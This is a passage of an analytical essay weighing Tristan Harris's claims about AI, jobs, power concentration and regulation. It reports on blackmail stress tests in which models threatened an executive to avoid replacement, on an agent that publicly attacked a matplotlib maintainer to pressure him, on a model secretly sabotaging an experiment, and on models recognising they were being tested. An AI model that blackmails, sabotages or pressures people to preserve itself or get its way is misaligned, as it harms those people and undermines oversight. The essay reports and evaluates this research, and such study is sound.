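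Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of the country's economy. That would require a huge tax, but a much richer country could bear it. Paying all 8 billion people $10 a day would take about a quarter of the world's output, and most of the money would have to cross borders. Harris exaggerates when he says customer service makes up a "huge percent" of jobs in the Philippines, since the whole outsourcing industry employs roughly 4% of the country's workers. He is right, though, that sharing the money across borders is the obstacle, because Filipino voters can tax what OpenAI sells them but have no say over the profits it makes elsewhere.

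Harris asks when a small group ever chose to share its wealth with everyone else, and neither he nor his host can think of a case. But redistribution has rarely depended on the generosity of the rich. Social Security, the American pension system that comes up in the same exchange, exists because Congress imposed a tax on wages. That tax would raise less as AI took over the work, so governments would need to tax profits instead.

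Whether they would do so depends on Harris's claim about political power. He argues that factory workers in the Industrial Revolution could demand better conditions because the factories needed them, but that a state that gets nearly all its income from AI companies wouldn't need its people. He therefore calls this "the last moment that human political power will matter".

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the argument more fully in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They contend that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI rebels. People's loss of influence in one area also adds to their loss in others. For example, companies that have grown rich on AI can influence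 the laws that would have restrained them.

One reply is that people would still have votes and could use them to tax and regulate. Angelo reports that 26 American states had enacted some kind of AI legislation by February 2026, despite lobbying. Politicians are also afraid to cut pensioners' benefits, even though most pensioners do no paid work. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on millions of workers, many of whom expect to draw a pension themselves, so their example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone were needed.

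States that depend on oil revenue are a closer parallel. Many of their governments need little from their citizens and give them little say. Norway is an exception, and it was a stable democracy with strong unions and a working tax system before it found oil. This suggests that Kulveit and colleagues are right about the pressure on citizens' influence, but that institutions built beforehand can withstand it. It also supports the more modest part of Harris's claim, that people should settle how to share the gains from AI while employers still need them. He has much less support for the idea that people will otherwise lose all their power.

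### What to watch by the end of 2027

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its payroll figures every month. In July 2026 they already showed faint signs of the same gap among workers up to the age of 34. If Harris is right, the gap should spread to experienced workers, departures should start to rise, and the less exposed occupations should stop making up for the losses. If the economists who expect slow change are right, the gap should stay limited to young workers or begin to close, even as more firms use AI.

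Output per hour would help to distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by an ordinary slump. If it grew by 4% or more a year while employment in jobs exposed to AI fell, replacement by AI would be the most likely explanation. If growth in output per hour and employment in those jobs were both weak, a poor economy would be a better explanation. The most direct evidence on whether people are adapting would come from tracking how long those who leave exposed jobs take to find other work and how much less it pays.

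## The narrow path between spreading AI's power and concentrating it

Harris fears that AI will give its owners too much power, but he also thinks it would be dangerous for everybody to have it. Late in the interview he tells Bartlett that if everyone gets the technology, it will cause catastrophes the law can't prevent. If a few companies or governments keep it, they could use surveillance and robot police to rule people who have no way to resist. He wants "something like a narrow path" between the two, but he spends only a few sentences on it.

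Harris (2025) had explained the idea more fully in *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk of 9 April, where he described the choice as two axes. One is spreading AI's power, which he calls "Let It Rip". Developers would publish their models, governments would deregulate, and every business, laboratory and 16-year-old would get the latest AI. The other is concentrating that power, which he calls "Lock It Down". Governments would regulate heavily and trust only a few companies, as they do with defence contractors. He thinks the first probably ends in chaos and the second in dystopia. On the narrow path between them, "AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level".

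The idea resembles one in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives only where the state is strong enough to stop people preying on one another but not too strong for its people to restrain. A country stays in that corridor when state and society both keep growing stronger, each in response to the other. The economist Sam Hammond discussed the book on Harris's podcast.

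### How each side fails

Harris uses "chaos" to mean floods of fakes and scams, easier attacks on critical infrastructure, and people doing dangerous new things with biology. It might begin with small incidents like one in 2026, when a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, turned down code from an AI agent and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call this a real-world warning sign in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions to act for its user. OpenClaw works with both closed and open models, so keeping models secret wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack. Harris proposes in *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a spring 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, that AI agents should need something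 like a driver's licence. His co-host Aza Raskin adds that whoever launches an agent should be legally liable for it.

As an example of dystopia, Harris cites in the same podcast Anthropic's dispute with the American Department of War over using the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute falls short of dystopia, but it shows how much can depend on a supplier's willingness to refuse. Under "Lock It Down", the government would also decide which companies may build AI, so a supplier would find it much harder to refuse.

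A country can also move towards chaos and dystopia at the same time. The Center's *The AI Roadmap* says that power over AI is becoming more concentrated even as the technology spreads through open-source releases. Millions of people can download a model while a few companies own the best ones and most of the chips.

### The best case for each side

People who favour open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, point out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers. If everyone has the same model, a hospital can search its own software for security holes before a criminal does, and outside researchers can examine the model without its maker's permission. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024, when Meta was publishing its best models, that large institutions could keep small bad actors in check if AI was widely available. Once millions of people have copies, no single company or government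 can switch the model off.

This argument works best for software, because a defender can often fix a security flaw soon after finding it. It is much weaker for biology, where a new pathogen could spread long before anyone had a vaccine. People who download a model can also train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it.

The main argument for having a few supervised developers is that a company can watch for misuse, cut off a user, and correct a fault for everybody at once if it keeps its model on its own servers. Inspectors could also get to know five companies far better than five thousand, and five would find it easier to agree on a slowdown. But a single theft or bad decision would then affect everyone, and Harris asks whom you would trust with "a million times more power" than anybody else.

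The value of secrecy depends largely on how long it would last. According to *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, an American government centre judged in April that DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. If that gap holds, locking down American models would delay the spread of a new ability by less than a year, unless China restricted its models too. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to prepare. One practical version of the narrow path would be to hold back each new ability until defenders had prepared for it, and then let it spread. This wouldn't work for abilities that nobody has a defence against.

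### The blackmail test

All of this assumes that whoever holds an AI can control it. Harris acknowledges that assumption, then says that AI "cannot be reliably controlled". If he is right, who holds it matters much less. He tells Bartlett that control is like a strategy game in which you seal the exits before your opponent reaches them, and that people would lose to something far smarter than they are. That argument is about future systems, and for present ones he relies heavily on an experiment.

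In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that handled email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was turning away from this goal, that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace Alex with a system that shared the company's new aims, and that Johnson was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it resorted to blackmail.

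Harris says that all the leading models did so "between 79 and 96% of the time". Nine of the 16 models fell in that range. The other seven had lower rates: GPT-4.5 Preview (67%), Claude Sonnet 3.7 (65%), Claude Opus 3 (51%), GPT-4o (15%), Claude Haiku 3.5 (10%), Qwen3-235B (9%) and Llama 4 Maverick (about 0%). His range matches a chart near the top of Anthropic's page that shows only five popular models, so he probably took it from there. He also thinks xAI's model may have reached 96%, but it scored 80%.

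He tells Bartlett that the AI blackmails the executive "to keep myself alive", and he doesn't mention the instruction to serve American interests. In another version of the test, Anthropic gave the models no goal and said that the replacement would have the same priorities as the old system. The rates fell, for some models to nothing:

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
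|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% |

Harris's description fits Claude Opus 4 fairly well and GPT-4.1 not at all. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so the instruction helped but was far from reliable.

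The researchers had also closed off the alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive. They kept revising the prompts to make two of their own models misbehave more often. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research of this kind to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They object that a contrived scene shows what a model can do but is weak evidence of what it tends to do.

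Aengus Lynch, who led the experiment, replies in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the models could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger says the researchers had made it very clear that this was a stress test, not normal use. But the experiment was partly meant for publicity. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

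Lynch's reply is enough to defend Anthropic's claim that safety training didn't reliably prevent such behaviour. It doesn't justify using the percentages to measure how AI behaves at work, and Anthropic knew of no real case. The artificial setting may even have made the models look better than they were. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to first consider whether the scene was a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it called the scene real and 6.5% of those where it called it a test.

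### The same test in 2026

Newer models differ widely in how often they blackmail. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, blackmailed in 0 to 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. Google keeps its model closed and DeepSeek publishes its own, so keeping a model closed doesn't by itself prevent blackmail.

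Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test. Training on good behaviour in similar scenes reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, misbehaviour fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement with far less data by training the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas of their own.

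This counts against Harris, since he treats the behaviour as inherent in AI, when it apparently responds to better training. But the models may have recognized the test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's original report on Haiku 4.5, which explains that the company declined to publish full results for these scenarios because the model's responses so often called them tests. Yet Anthropic's series of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) also found that models mostly refused or hedged in two of the scenarios, and concluded that a real test would need harder and less public ones.

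In another test scenario, a simulated AI laboratory, Lynch and colleagues found that in 11 of 20 runs Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. Ten of the other eleven models never did so secretly, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would bring out such behaviour, so these rates don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

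The evidence suggests that some developers control their models much better than others, and that nobody can yet be sure how well any of them do it. Anthropic calls fully aligning highly intelligent models "still an unsolved problem". The differences between developers are a good reason for the mandatory testing Harris wants, though he hasn't shown that control is impossible.

### Where Harris's measures stand

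In April 2026, Harris's Center set out seven principles in its *AI Roadmap*. Companies should build AI safely and transparently, owe the public a duty of care, and design products around human well-being. AI shouldn't automate away meaningful work or come at the expense of people's rights. Countries should agree on limits, and society should balance power over AI. Several of Harris's proposals to Bartlett would put these principles into law, and American states have adopted parts of them.

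States have done most on transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

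None of this requires a model to pass a safety test. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California sets no standard for a model to meet before release, and that audits under another law, SB 813, are voluntary. In September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors inside the companies, and kill switches. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California applies SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

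Harris wants insiders to be able to speak out without losing their stock options. SB 53 forbids retaliation, but only against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. He has made less progress on liability. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost its liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying weakened it. Harris said in spring 2026 that several states were advancing liability laws.

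California also regulates AI companions. Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, their makers must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Children can still use the companions. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025.

Harris's two most ambitious proposals have made the least progress. He suggests that an international body monitor the world's advanced chips, but none does, and the leading companies are still building general AI. Even the state laws may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years, and Moses says that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's.

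### What the path leaves undecided

Harris defines the path mainly by what it avoids. In his talk, he says that once everyone agrees the current course is insane, they should look for another "even if we don't know what it is yet". That may be enough to start a movement, but it doesn't help a legislator decide how to handle an open-weight model that teaches chemistry well and also makes it slightly easier to produce a poison. Both camps want to avoid chaos and dystopia, but they disagree about which is the greater danger in a case like this.

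Harris proposes product liability for open models, but he doesn't say in the talk or the interview whether developers should be liable only for dangers they could have foreseen and removed, or for anything people do with altered copies. Open models would survive under the narrower rule and probably become safer. Under the broader rule, few companies would dare to release open models, so a measure meant to prevent chaos would lead to the concentrated power of "Lock It Down".

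Bartlett doubts that governments would stay on the path. He says they will choose surveillance because everyone wants fewer stabbings. Harris agrees that they have this incentive, but replies that every new power calls for a new right to offset it. For example, nobody needed a right to their own likeness until AI could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. But rights against a government need independent courts and a public strong enough to make officials obey them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, liberty lasts only while society keeps up with the state. If people lose bargaining power along with their jobs, as Harris expects, they will find it harder to defend the new rights.

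He was more specific on the Center for Humane Technology podcast, where he proposed laws to prevent the scenarios in various films. A "No HAL 9000" law would keep AI out of sensitive infrastructure unless someone could verify that it was controllable. The rule is clear, but nobody yet knows how to carry it out. Anthropic, for example, admits that its own audits can't rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action.

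Monitoring the world's compute would itself concentrate power. Harris compares advanced chips to uranium, but far more companies and universities depend on computing than on uranium. Those monitoring the chips could learn who was training what, and those enforcing the limits could decide who may build AI. Under the nuclear treaty that Harris admires, five countries kept their weapons while most others promised never to build any. The cryptographic proofs he suggests would make monitoring less intrusive, but they wouldn't settle who sets the limit or who gets an exemption. Governments could share that power by requiring several rivals to agree before anyone shut down a data centre. They could also leave most users alone by monitoring only the largest data centres, at least until smaller ones could train dangerous models too.

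Narrow AI is at a commercial disadvantage because a company can spread the cost of one general model over thousands of uses and offer customers a tutor, a translator and a programmer for one price. So if Harris's rule about incentives holds, general AI will usually win. There are exceptions, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. But Harris's example of the kind of tutor he wants is Khan Academy, which launched its AI tutor, Khanmigo, on OpenAI's general model GPT-4. A tutor like that may be much better for a child than an AI companion, but it doesn't slow the race to AGI, because somebody has to build the general model first.

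Harris proposes changing the incentive through liability. That could work for AI companions, where parents can sue, but not for the catastrophe he fears most, which might leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. To prevent that catastrophe, governments would have to limit general AI directly, which would still require monitoring compute.
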